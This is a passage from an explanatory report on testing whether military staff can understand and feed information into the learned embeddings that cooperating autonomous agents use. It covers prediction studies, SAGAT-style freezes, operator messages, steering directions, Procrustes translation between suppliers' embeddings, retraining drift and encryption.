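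At each decision, participants predicted the attack before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. Their accuracy varied markedly between decisions, and there was no evidence that any group improved during the session.

Participants also described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored higher than people who had seen neither (p = .005). Scores differed significantly between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not (p = .012), while the effect of saliency maps was marginal (p = .086). The groups that wrote better descriptions at the end had not become better at predicting the agent's moves during the study. A commander who can explain well how an agent works may therefore still fail to predict its next move.

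The reward bars also helped a few people find a fault. The agent had learned to expect penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. But about half of the 124 participants saw the bars, and most of them did not mention the fault. Participants also had up to eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than an officer would have with a tank approaching.

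Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with Pac-Man. Participants looked at three frames, either as screenshots or as saliency maps, and predicted the next move. They also circled the objects they thought had influenced it. Asking for the reason helps separate understanding from luck, because someone can correctly predict "down" while thinking that Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost rather than heading for food. Karten and colleagues summarise both studies as showing that observers predicted no better than chance, even with explanations. Anderson and colleagues put more emphasis on the differences between situations, which suggests that a trial needs many different decisions.

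Scoring operators' predictions becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reuses the four-way predictions from Anderson and colleagues' experiment to examine such scoring. Marking answers right or wrong works reasonably well with four choices, where a guess is right 25% of the time, but with 40 choices nearly every answer is wrong. If the vehicle fires at a tank, an officer who expected it to fire at the neighboring tank has understood more than an officer who expected it to retreat, and deserves partial credit.

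The display also limits how high anyone can score. In the earlier example of a screen that hides one of two numbers, the best possible score is 70%. An officer could also reach 70% by always answering "withdraw", so the tester has to check whether the officer's answers change with the display.

### Freezing the task to ask questions

Predictions test one part of situation awareness. To test the rest, researchers often use Mica Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). The tester pauses a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the participants' screens, and asks them what is happening. The simulation then resumes, and the tester later compares the answers with the simulator's record.

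The questions follow Endsley's three levels. For the vehicle behind the ridge, testers might ask operators where the nearest enemy tank is (perception), which friendly units that tank can hit (comprehension), and where it will be in five minutes (projection).

Freezing the task lets testers measure people's understanding before hindsight can change it, but the interruption may disturb the work, and participants learn from the first few questions what to memorise. Blanking the screens also penalises officers who sensibly leave details on the map and look them up when needed. Testers can account for this by leaving the screen on for some questions and recording how long each answer takes.

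*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes two experiments on teams of people and machines, one with situation awareness questions and one in Minecraft. In the Minecraft task, a person builds a house under time pressure with a robot that gathers materials and leaves the surplus in a chest. Some participants see the robot's decision rules as a tree diagram while they work.

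All the robots in that task run the same policy, but they can behave very differently because they respond to their human partner's actions. The same would be true of a vehicle that responds to an officer's orders. Two officers in a live exercise would soon face different battles, and a question about the northern crossing might make sense for only one of them. Recorded battles give every officer the same situations, but the officers cannot influence events. A tester could first use recordings to compare displays, then run live exercises and take the correct answers from each session's log.

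### Trust ratings, visible clusters and model judges

Trust in a display is useful only if it falls when the display is wrong. Asking officers whether they like or trust the display takes much less effort than freezing a simulation, but it does not test for this. Suppose officers report an average confidence of 85% when a tank symbol is correct and 84% when it is a phantom. The display would score well on a trust questionnaire, although the officers can barely tell a real tank from a false one. A tester should therefore collect a confidence rating with each answer and compare the ratings with the share of correct answers.

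Developers also present plots in which an embedding forms neat clusters. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that calculates several scores for such clustering. On artificial data with five clearly separated groups, the silhouette score was 0.89, and a measure of how easily a program can learn the group labels reached its maximum of 1. On data with no such structure, the scores were 0.01 and 0.23. Guessing among five groups would give 0.20 on the second measure.

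These scores describe the distances between points in an embedding. A high score makes it likely that a program could sort tanks from trucks, but it doesn't show whether a person could. Researchers usually colour the points by their known labels, and an operator rarely sees that view. If an officer has only an unlabelled cloud of dots, or a map whose symbols come from a different part of the embedding, the clusters don't help. The orderly embeddings of Toquebiau and colleagues' agents are promising because order could make information easier to find, but someone still has to test whether staff can find it.

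A language model could also answer the test questions in place of officers. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) gives some evidence of how well this works. Its system describes in plain words what training has taught a language model to do, such as "increase response length and verbosity". A second model then judges how well sample responses fit each description. When 15 online workers made 400 such judgements with similar instructions, the correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.497.

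A correlation of about 0.5 means that the model's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's scores. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two people judging the same response. If that were also about 0.5, the model would predict a person's score nearly as well as another worker would. If it were 0.9, the model's scores would miss most of what people agree on.

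In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed 20 people sample responses from successive stages of training and asked which of four descriptions fitted the change. Participants were right 39.9% of the time when the system chose the samples and 25.5% when the samples were random; guessing would give 25%. The system had already used model judges to filter out descriptions that people were expected to find hard to apply. The right description was evidently still not easy to recognise, although the wrong answers were deliberately plausible.

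Both experiments concerned written responses, so their figures don't apply to maps. A model that reads a symbol's coordinates from a data file also has an easier task than an officer who must find the symbol on a crowded screen while the radio is on. Model judges could still help find questions that are ambiguous or have no correct answer before a trial. Before using models in place of officers, a tester would have to show that the models make the same mistakes as officers on the same displays.

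### A common picture without a common understanding

People can read a display correctly and still disagree about what it means. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) argues that shared awareness requires more than shared information, because people may attach different meanings to the same battlefield report.

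This can easily happen between emergency services. Suppose a fire commander and an ambulance commander look at the same map, which shows a fire, a school with 40 people inside, and a bridge. The fire commander sees that the fire is moving away from the school and concludes that the people can stay. The ambulance commander sees that the fire is moving towards the bridge, which is the only way out, and concludes that everyone must leave now. Both have read every symbol correctly, so adding more symbols might not help either of them discover the disagreement.

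The two commanders don't need identical knowledge. Under Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which Humr and colleagues quote, each member follows the specific facts their responsibilities require. The ambulance commander, for example, can ignore hydrant pressure. To test common understanding, evaluators should therefore question the two commanders separately, mainly about judgements that both roles depend on, such as how long the school can wait.

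Individual scores don't show whether commanders make the same mistakes. Suppose a fire commander and an ambulance commander each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They might give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, in which case comparing answers would not reveal any mistakes. Or they might both be right about 60 questions, with each alone right about a different 20. They would then disagree on 40 questions, and each disagreement would give them a chance to find a mistake by talking. A shared decoded map could push a staff towards the first case, because everyone would be relying on the same false features.

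Humr and colleagues go further and conclude that autonomous systems cannot develop shared awareness with people. One reason they give is that such systems can't reason about what would happen if things were different. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, so it doesn't settle the question for any particular system. A tester can at least check a practical version of the claim by asking an officer what the vehicle would do if the tank were at the other crossing, then comparing the answer with what the vehicle's policy does in that case.

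### A trial for a command staff

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers. A trial for a command post should recruit serving staff officers and could use recorded battles from the TigerClaw scenario.

Each officer would work with one of three displays of the same battles. The first is the map decoded from the agents' embedding. The second is a conventional map that plots the agents' own sightings with the time of each one, which gives the officer much the same evidence without the decoder's predictions. The third is drawn from the simulator's true record. No army could have this perfect map in the field, but it separates errors caused by the decoder from those caused by the layout or the training. If officers answer 90% of questions correctly with the perfect map and 70% with the decoded one, the decoder's mistakes probably explain the difference. If they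 score 70% with both, a more accurate decoder is unlikely to help, and the designers should work on the layout or the training.

The tester would assign officers to the displays at random, give all of them the same amount of practice, and freeze the recording 12 times. The questions could look like this:

| Question | What it tests | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the nearest live enemy tank? | Perception | Simulator's record |
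| Which friendly units can it hit now? | Comprehension of a threat | Weapon ranges and true positions |
| Which enemy symbols are out of date? | Gaps in information | Log of sightings |
| Where could the company cross the wadi without being seen? | Recognising an opportunity | Officers who study the full record beforehand |
| What will the vehicle do next? | Prediction | Agent's recorded action |
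| Would it do the same if the tank were at the other crossing? | Understanding of the agent's reasons | Policy run again with the tank moved |
| How sure are you of each answer? | Calibrated trust | Share of answers that are correct |

For the question about moving the tank, the tester must use battles in which the agent would have information about the tank's new position. Otherwise the answer would depend on whether the agent had that information.

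In three of the 12 freezes, the display should be wrong, with a clue elsewhere that would let a careful officer detect the error. A destroyed tank might still appear at full strength although the radio log records the kill. A live tank might be missing although a scout reported it two minutes earlier. A small ellipse might suggest a precise position for a tank that nobody has seen for ten minutes. The perfect map cannot contain these errors, so the tester would use these freezes to compare only the other two displays. If one of the errors doesn't occur on the conventional map by itself, the tester could insert an equivalent one to find out whether officers detect errors better on one display than on the other.

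The tester should report these three freezes separately, because an officer who believes everything on the screen would still score 75% by being right about the other nine. Distrusting everything would let an officer detect all three errors, but that officer would not use the display even when it was correct. Adding more errors would give the tester more data, but it would also teach officers to be suspicious of a display they would normally accept.

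The number of participants depends on the comparison. Suppose the army requires officers to answer more than 80% of questions correctly, and the designers expect 90%. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of passing a display that only reaches 80%, and an 80% chance of passing one that reaches 90%, the approximate number of independent answers is:

n = [(1.645 √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

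The 83 answers are for comparing one display with a fixed standard. Detecting a difference between two displays, when officers score 90% with one and 80% with the other, takes about 157 independent answers for each display, because chance affects both scores.

As in the junction experiment, answers from the same officer are not independent. If each officer answers a given type of question at all 12 freezes, and any two of those answers have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many answers as it would if they were independent. The tester therefore needs 15 officers for the fixed standard, or 28 per display to compare displays, for a total of 84 across all three.

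Testing whether officers notice the wrong displays takes even more people, because each officer sees only three of them. With the same correlation, distinguishing a 90% error detection rate on one display from 80% on another would take 63 officers per display. Few armies would release that many staff officers for an experiment. The tester could instead have each officer use every display, with different battles and in varying order, as Owaki and colleagues did with their 40 participants. This usually takes fewer people, because each officer serves as their own comparison. However, someone who catches a phantom on the first display may then look for phantoms on the next.

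Officers should answer alone at first. Once they can discuss the map, a crew of five produces one shared opinion instead of five separate ones, so the tester would have to count crews instead of people. Crews should then answer together, because discussion may correct some of the misreadings that the individual tests reveal, or may spread them if the most senior person in the room believes in a tank that isn't there.

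## Letting operators add information and keeping meanings stable

Sur and colleagues call their method "human-machine interchangeable" because an operator could also send observations through the agents' own encoder. They didn't test this, but it might work for a soldier standing beside the ground vehicle, whose view is roughly the same as the vehicle's. An officer in a command post usually has a map, someone else's report and some uncertainty about the situation, and the encoder can't take much of that as input.

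### What the encoder needs

The encoder takes a list of numbers written from one unit's viewpoint. For each other unit in view, the list gives the distance, relative coordinates, health, shield and type, and whether the unit is within shooting range. The list also includes the observing unit's health, shield and type. In addition to the list, the encoder receives the observing unit's last action.

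Suppose a villager says a tank was at the northern crossing twenty minutes ago, and the officer is 60% sure the report is true. The command post is eight kilometres from the crossing. In training, the encoder received numbers only for units within an agent's sight range, so a tank that far away would probably be out-of-distribution. The officer's software could instead invent an observer 500 metres south of the crossing and encode what that observer would see. But the software would have to make up the observer's health, type and last action, and the agents might then count on support from a friendly unit that doesn't exist.

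The list has no place for the officer's doubt or the age of the report. If the software entered that doubt as a health value of 0.6, the agents' input would describe a damaged tank. The officer also can't report that a patrol searched a wood and found nothing, because a row of zeros can mean either a dead unit or one that is out of view.

The reason for holding the road is a purpose, not an observation. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a separate display, called Goal Terrain, for goals, subgoals, progress and likely outcomes, which both people and agents could query. The concept has no test results, but it would let an officer state a purpose without recording it as a sighting. The Army laboratory's 2019 command embedding accepted sentences, though its training covered only five.

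### From a report to a message

The officer's software would have to take several steps, each of which can go wrong:

| Step | In the example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the report into fields | Tank, northern crossing, 20 minutes ago, 60% sure | The encoder drops the age and the doubt |
| Match it with the map | The map already shows a tank one kilometre away | One tank becomes two, or two become one |
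| Choose a viewpoint and convert the position | Invented observer 500 metres to the south | The observer appears as a friendly unit |
| Encode and send | Observation plus a summary of the whole battlefield | The agents have no place for an extra sender |
| Keep the fact current | Resend it until a drone checks the crossing | The agents forget the tank, or keep it after it has left |
| Withdraw it | The villager saw a tractor | No message means "disregard my last report" |

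Sending messages is difficult for an operator because each message also includes the sender's estimate of the whole battlefield. To produce that estimate, the command post would need to run the full network and receive every agent's messages. An out-of-date estimate could make the other agents' estimates less accurate. The networks also take one message from each agent in the team, so the designers would have to give the operator a slot during training, or the operator would have to use the slot of a destroyed unit.

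Withdrawing a report is difficult because the agents' recurrent network blends each message into its 64 numbers, leaving no separate entry to delete. The operator could send a new observation of an empty crossing, but that would be encoded as a row of zeros, which may not cancel the earlier report.

Before sending an officer's message, the software could decode it and display the result. If the tank appears at the wrong crossing, the officer can correct the message. This preview takes little computation and would catch many conversion errors, though it doesn't show how the agents' policies will respond.

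A better solution would be to train the agents with simulated operators, whose reports would arrive late and sometimes be wrong. Each report would include its age and confidence, so the agents could learn how much weight to give it. People can learn to send messages in a machine's code, at least for places on a small grid, since Karten and colleagues' participants did better as senders with prototype tokens than with one-hot codes.

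### Writing into the agent's memory

Engineers could also bypass the encoder and change an agent's memory directly. One way is to increase the combination of numbers that a probe uses to detect "tank at the northern crossing", though the best combination for detecting a fact may be a poor one for inserting it.

Suppose two numbers in the memory are both higher by 1, on average, when the tank is there. Both also vary for unrelated reasons, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. If they vary independently, the best detector divides each average difference by its variance, which gives the first number a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1. An engineer who added these weights, (0.25, 1), to the memory would raise the first number by only a quarter of what a real sighting does on average. Adding the average difference, (1, 1), would come closer to the effect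 of a real sighting.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this pattern in three language models. They tested directions ranging from the best detector to the average difference, adjusting the strength of each so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that changed the models' behaviour most were closer to the average difference than the best detectors were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and network layer. Nobody has repeated the test on StarCraft agents, whose memories are far smaller.

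In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. Models became 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to decline to answer when their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more likely when they had repeated the same wrong answer. An officer who wants to make an agent doubt a phantom tank might likewise find that the intervention works least well when the agent is most confident.

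### A test with a known fact

A simulator allows a direct test of operator input. The tester picks a moment when a tank is at the northern crossing and no agent can see it, then runs the battle three times from that moment. In the first run, nobody reports the tank, and in the second, an operator adds it to the shared representation. In the third, a drone flies over and sees it.

The tester should check every agent's map, since a fact can reach one agent but not the next. The agents' actions should become more like those in the version with the drone. Everything unrelated, such as the position and health of other units, should stay as it was in the version without a report.

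For example, suppose the vehicle reverses in 20 of 100 battles without a report, in 80 after the drone's sighting, and in 35 after the operator's message. The operator's message has (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 25%, of the effect of a sighting. If the tank appears correctly on the map in 95 of the battles with the operator's message, the officer will believe that the agents know about it, although their policies mostly disregard the report. Editing the embedding can reveal the same gap between what the map shows and how the agents act, but this test enters the report the way an operator would.

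The tester should also insert a tank that isn't there, withdraw it, and count the steps until it disappears from every map. In another set of battles, the operator's report should conflict with a drone's sighting. An agent would be easy to mislead if it always accepted the operator's report, but the operator's channel would be pointless if the agent always accepted the drone's sighting instead.

### Translating between two suppliers' embeddings

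A message from an operator or agent may also have to reach machines from another supplier or an allied army, whose networks will have learned different numbers for the same situations. But *Perception Stitching* (2024) notes that embeddings learned from different random starting points, or for different robot bodies, are often approximately related by an *isometry*, a transformation that preserves distances. If so, engineers can translate between two networks by rotating one's embedding space onto the other's.

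They first choose *anchors*, which are items that both sides can encode, such as the same photograph of a tank. With aᵢ for supplier A's embedding of anchor i and bᵢ for supplier B's, they look for the rotation R that makes this sum smallest:

Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖², with RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I allows turning and mirroring but no stretching. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists the technique as *Procrustes analysis* and credits it to a paper from 1966. In two dimensions, leaving out mirror images, the best angle θ satisfies:

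tan θ = Σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) / Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

In this invented example, the tank and the truck are anchors:

| Item | Supplier A | Supplier B | A's embedding after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, 1) | (−1.1, −0.1) | (−1, 0) |
| Artillery | (0.6, 0.8) | Not known | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The top of the fraction is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 and the bottom is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees. The rotation doesn't fit the anchors perfectly, but it gives an estimate for the artillery, which the suppliers never compared. With the tank as the only anchor, a mirror image would fit just as well as a rotation and would put the artillery at about (0.8, 0.6), on the opposite side. A space of 64 numbers that uses all its dimensions needs at least 64 independent anchors to rule out such errors. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) reports better results with few or no anchors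 from a method that also compares how thousands of points in each space relate to their neighbours.

Military researchers tried this kind of translation for coalitions. *Semantic Vector Space Mapping for Edge of Network Coalition Operations* (Bent, Millar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for partners to find each other's software services by comparing embeddings, even if they won't share the training data behind them. According to *Semantic Vector Mapping for Coalition Operations*, a summary from the DAIS research programme, which included IBM, Cardiff University and the Army Research Laboratory, partners need to exchange only a relatively small number of vectors for concepts they share. The demonstration used word embeddings from open sources. A later abstract from the engineering society SPIE describes extending the work to compact binary vectors, typically 1,000 to 10,000 bits long,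 for use over poor radio links.

Reinforcement learning agents offer a harder test, because the receiving network has to act on the translation. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, connected the encoder of one trained agent to the decision network of another. They tried this with and without a fitted map, which could include a shift as well as a linear transformation:

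| Game and difference between the two agents | Score without a map | Score with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing, separate training only | 175 | 822 |
| Car racing, encoder trained with a more distant camera | 152 | 714 |
| Moon landing, separate training only | −413 | 19 |
| Moon landing, decision network trained for weaker gravity | −276 | −242 |

In car racing, the combined agents performed about as well as agents trained as a whole. In the landing game, they scored 19, compared with 221 for an agent trained as a whole. The map gave matching images nearly identical representations in both games, with cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight mismatch can send a landing off course. A coalition therefore shouldn't approve a translation on its similarity score alone.

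Anchors were easy to collect in these games because the researchers could replay the same actions in two versions of a game or recolour the images. Ricciardi and colleagues acknowledge that this would be harder in unpredictable environments. Two suppliers could feed the same recordings through both encoders if their drones used the same type of camera, but a camera drone and a radar drone would have to observe the same scenes together.

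Maps may also work better for reading a network's representations than for changing them. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes from one language model to another, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Directions for changing behaviour kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. A map also cannot supply a concept that the receiving network lacks. If supplier B's network has never learned about mines, supplier A's embedding of a mine will still map to some point in B's space, and B's decoder may display whatever concept is nearest.

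### Training a new agent to match a partner

Designers can teach an agent that is still in training to use a partner's embedding from the start. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, treat this as learning a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, where either choice works as long as everyone makes the same one.

Their method uses two kinds of data from the partner. A few *paired* examples show the partner's outputs for particular inputs, while a larger set of *unpaired* outputs shows only what the partner's outputs look like. A second network, the adversary, is trained to distinguish the new agent's outputs from the partner's, and the agent is trained to make them indistinguishable. This rules out many conventions, so the paired examples only have to identify the partner's convention among those that remain. In the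 best case, two paired examples were enough for a closer match than earlier methods achieved.

The same researchers later applied the method to embeddings and to human partners. They designed layouts that people might find natural, such as handwritten digits arranged like a telephone keypad, and trained networks to use them. Online workers then placed a point on the layout to tell the network which digit they had seen, and the network identified it correctly about 70% of the time. When workers only had to indicate whether the digit was odd or even, on a layout with two groups, 99% of 70 attempts succeeded. The tasks were very simple, but people did write into a learned embedding, which the StarCraft study only proposed.

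In a task about predicting where a person's hand was heading, workers who had to choose an encoding did better with rough sketches of the movement, while those who had to interpret one did better with single points. The best form for an officer's input may therefore differ from the best form for the display. For example, a staff might draw an enemy column's route on a map and receive a single symbol with an arrow in return.

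### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Researchers can match embeddings to a hand-designed layout for ten digits, but nobody could draw a layout for every situation in a war. They instead compare embeddings with people's judgements of similarity. In a common test, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Researchers then check whether the embedding of that picture is the one furthest from the other two.

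Networks that are better at their task don't necessarily agree more with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but not consistently more human-like, although a linear transformation trained on human choices improved their agreement with people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) retrained the networks themselves. In one setting, their agreement with people rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%. The network with the highest final agreement had started at about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

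People agreed with one another 61.9% of the time, and the retrained networks agreed with people more often than that. This is possible because a network can learn the most popular choice, which individuals often don't make. Language models also show some agreement with people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an analysis of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, made by people and by two models from OpenAI and Google. Each group's choices fitted a space of 66 dimensions, including interpretable ones such as "animal-related", and the models' spaces strongly resembled the human one.

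A single fixed distance can't reproduce all human judgements, because what counts as similar depends on the purpose. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites research from the 1980s in which changing the weight of each dimension to suit the context gave a much better fit:

d² = Σ wₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Suppose the two dimensions are weight and firepower, with a tank at (1, 1), an armoured recovery vehicle at (1, 0) and a truck at (0, 0). An engineer checking a bridge cares only about weight, so the tank and the recovery vehicle count as identical and the truck is the odd one out. A platoon under attack cares only about firepower, so the tank is the odd one out. An embedding trained on average human choices would suit neither perfectly.

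Human-like similarity could make an embedding easier to learn and its errors less surprising, because the network would mistake a tank for another armoured vehicle rather than a tree. Such similarity doesn't show that the tank is in the right place or that the agent's policy uses the distinction. Conversely, *Aligned Machine* (2026), which collects human choices through a public website to test embeddings, warns that good performance on a task doesn't show whether an embedding agrees with human judgement.

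### How retraining can change meanings

An army will have good reasons to retrain its agents, such as new enemy equipment or GPS jamming. But retraining can change what an embedding means without changing how well the agents fight.

Suppose an embedding holds danger and fuel, in that order, with values (0.9, 0.2). After retraining, the encoder puts fuel first and the policy has learned the new order, so the agent behaves as before. An officer whose station still has the old decoder would see low danger and plenty of fuel, even though the vehicle is in serious danger and nearly out of fuel.

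Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this freedom in networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

W₂ W₁ x = (W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) x

One layer transforms the embedding by Q and the next undoes the change, so the output is the same for every input x. Q could, for example, swap danger and fuel. To show how much embeddings can vary without changing the output, the researchers chose weights that arranged the embeddings of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

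Tolerance of noise in the network's own weights restricted the embedding to an arrangement that reflected the task, but good results on new data and tolerance of noisy inputs didn't. The exact results apply to simple linear networks, though simulations of more complicated ones followed the same principles. In an army, a retrained team could therefore pass every win-rate test, including tests with new layouts and poor sensors, and still have an embedding that the old displays show incorrectly.

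Retraining can also remove information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two models can agree on a task while discarding different details that the task doesn't need. For example, the old agents might have encoded the difference between a fuel truck and an ambulance by accident, and the retrained ones might not.

### Keeping meanings stable

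Designers can hold an embedding in place by saving a set of reference situations, encoding them with the old network, and penalising the new network for moving them:

total error = task error + μ Σ ‖E_new(xᵢ) − E_old(xᵢ)‖²

These situations are also anchors, but they link two versions of one agent instead of two suppliers. If the weight μ is too low, the meanings can still drift, but if it is too high, the agents can't learn a distinction that the old embedding lacked, such as between a tank and a new inflatable decoy. The alternative is to let the embedding change and then fit a map from the new version to the old one. This would correct the swap of danger and fuel but couldn't restore the difference between a fuel truck and an ambulance.

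Software engineers rerun old test cases after every change, a practice called *regression testing*. For a shared embedding, the tests should connect old and new parts:

- The old decoder reads the new agents' embeddings of the saved situations.
- The new agents receive operator messages saved from earlier exercises.
- Old and new agents fight in the same team, because an army can't update every drone on the same day.
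- Analysts list the situations in which the agents send each prototype token and compare them with the old list.

Test results need to be reported separately for each type of unit. If only 20 of 1,000 saved situations involve artillery and the decoder fails on all 20, the overall pass rate can still be 98%. The tests should also cover the full state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that agreement on a detailed task guarantees agreement on any coarser task derived from it, but not the reverse. For example, two decoders can agree that a unit is a vehicle but disagree on its exact type.

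If a meaning has to change, operators need training before the update reaches them. A familiar token with a new meaning is more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because an officer who doesn't recognise a token will look it up. The screen should show which version each agent is running. An army could release updates frequently as long as they pass tests with the old decoder, and save any that change meanings for a few planned dates with time for practice.

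### Unreadable messages and encrypted messages

Sur and colleagues didn't test the claimed secrecy of their embeddings against anyone trying to read them. An enemy knows where its own tanks are, so if it could record the agents' messages and match them with its tanks' positions at the time, it would have the labelled examples needed to train a decoder. Nobody has shown how many hours of messages this would take.

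A message is *encrypted* if a cipher has scrambled it with a secret key. A good cipher keeps it unreadable even to an enemy who knows the method and has many earlier messages in both original and scrambled form. An embedding is unreadable only until someone learns how it represents situations. Similar situations tend to produce similar embeddings, and the translation methods described above depend on that regularity.

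The code is also hard to protect, because every friendly agent and operator needs it. One captured drone could let the enemy forge messages as well as read them. The StarCraft design allows agents to include an identity number, but a forger could copy it. An army can replace a compromised key within minutes, but replacing a compromised embedding means retraining the agents, which took 20 million simulation steps in the StarCraft study, and then retraining the operators.

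Ordinary encryption would solve most of this while adding little data. If a message contains 32 numbers of four bytes each, it is 128 bytes long, and a widely used cipher that also detects forgeries adds 28 bytes. With that protection, an obscure embedding offers little extra secrecy, so designers can use named concepts or words without giving up much security.

Encryption also gives a coalition more control over what it shares. Once a partner has enough anchors to fit a map, it can translate any embedding it receives, including those on subjects the anchors never covered. Separate keys can restrict which messages the partner can open. If the partner leaves the coalition, the remaining members can change their keys the same day, but the partner's map will keep working on any embedding it obtains until they retrain their agents.
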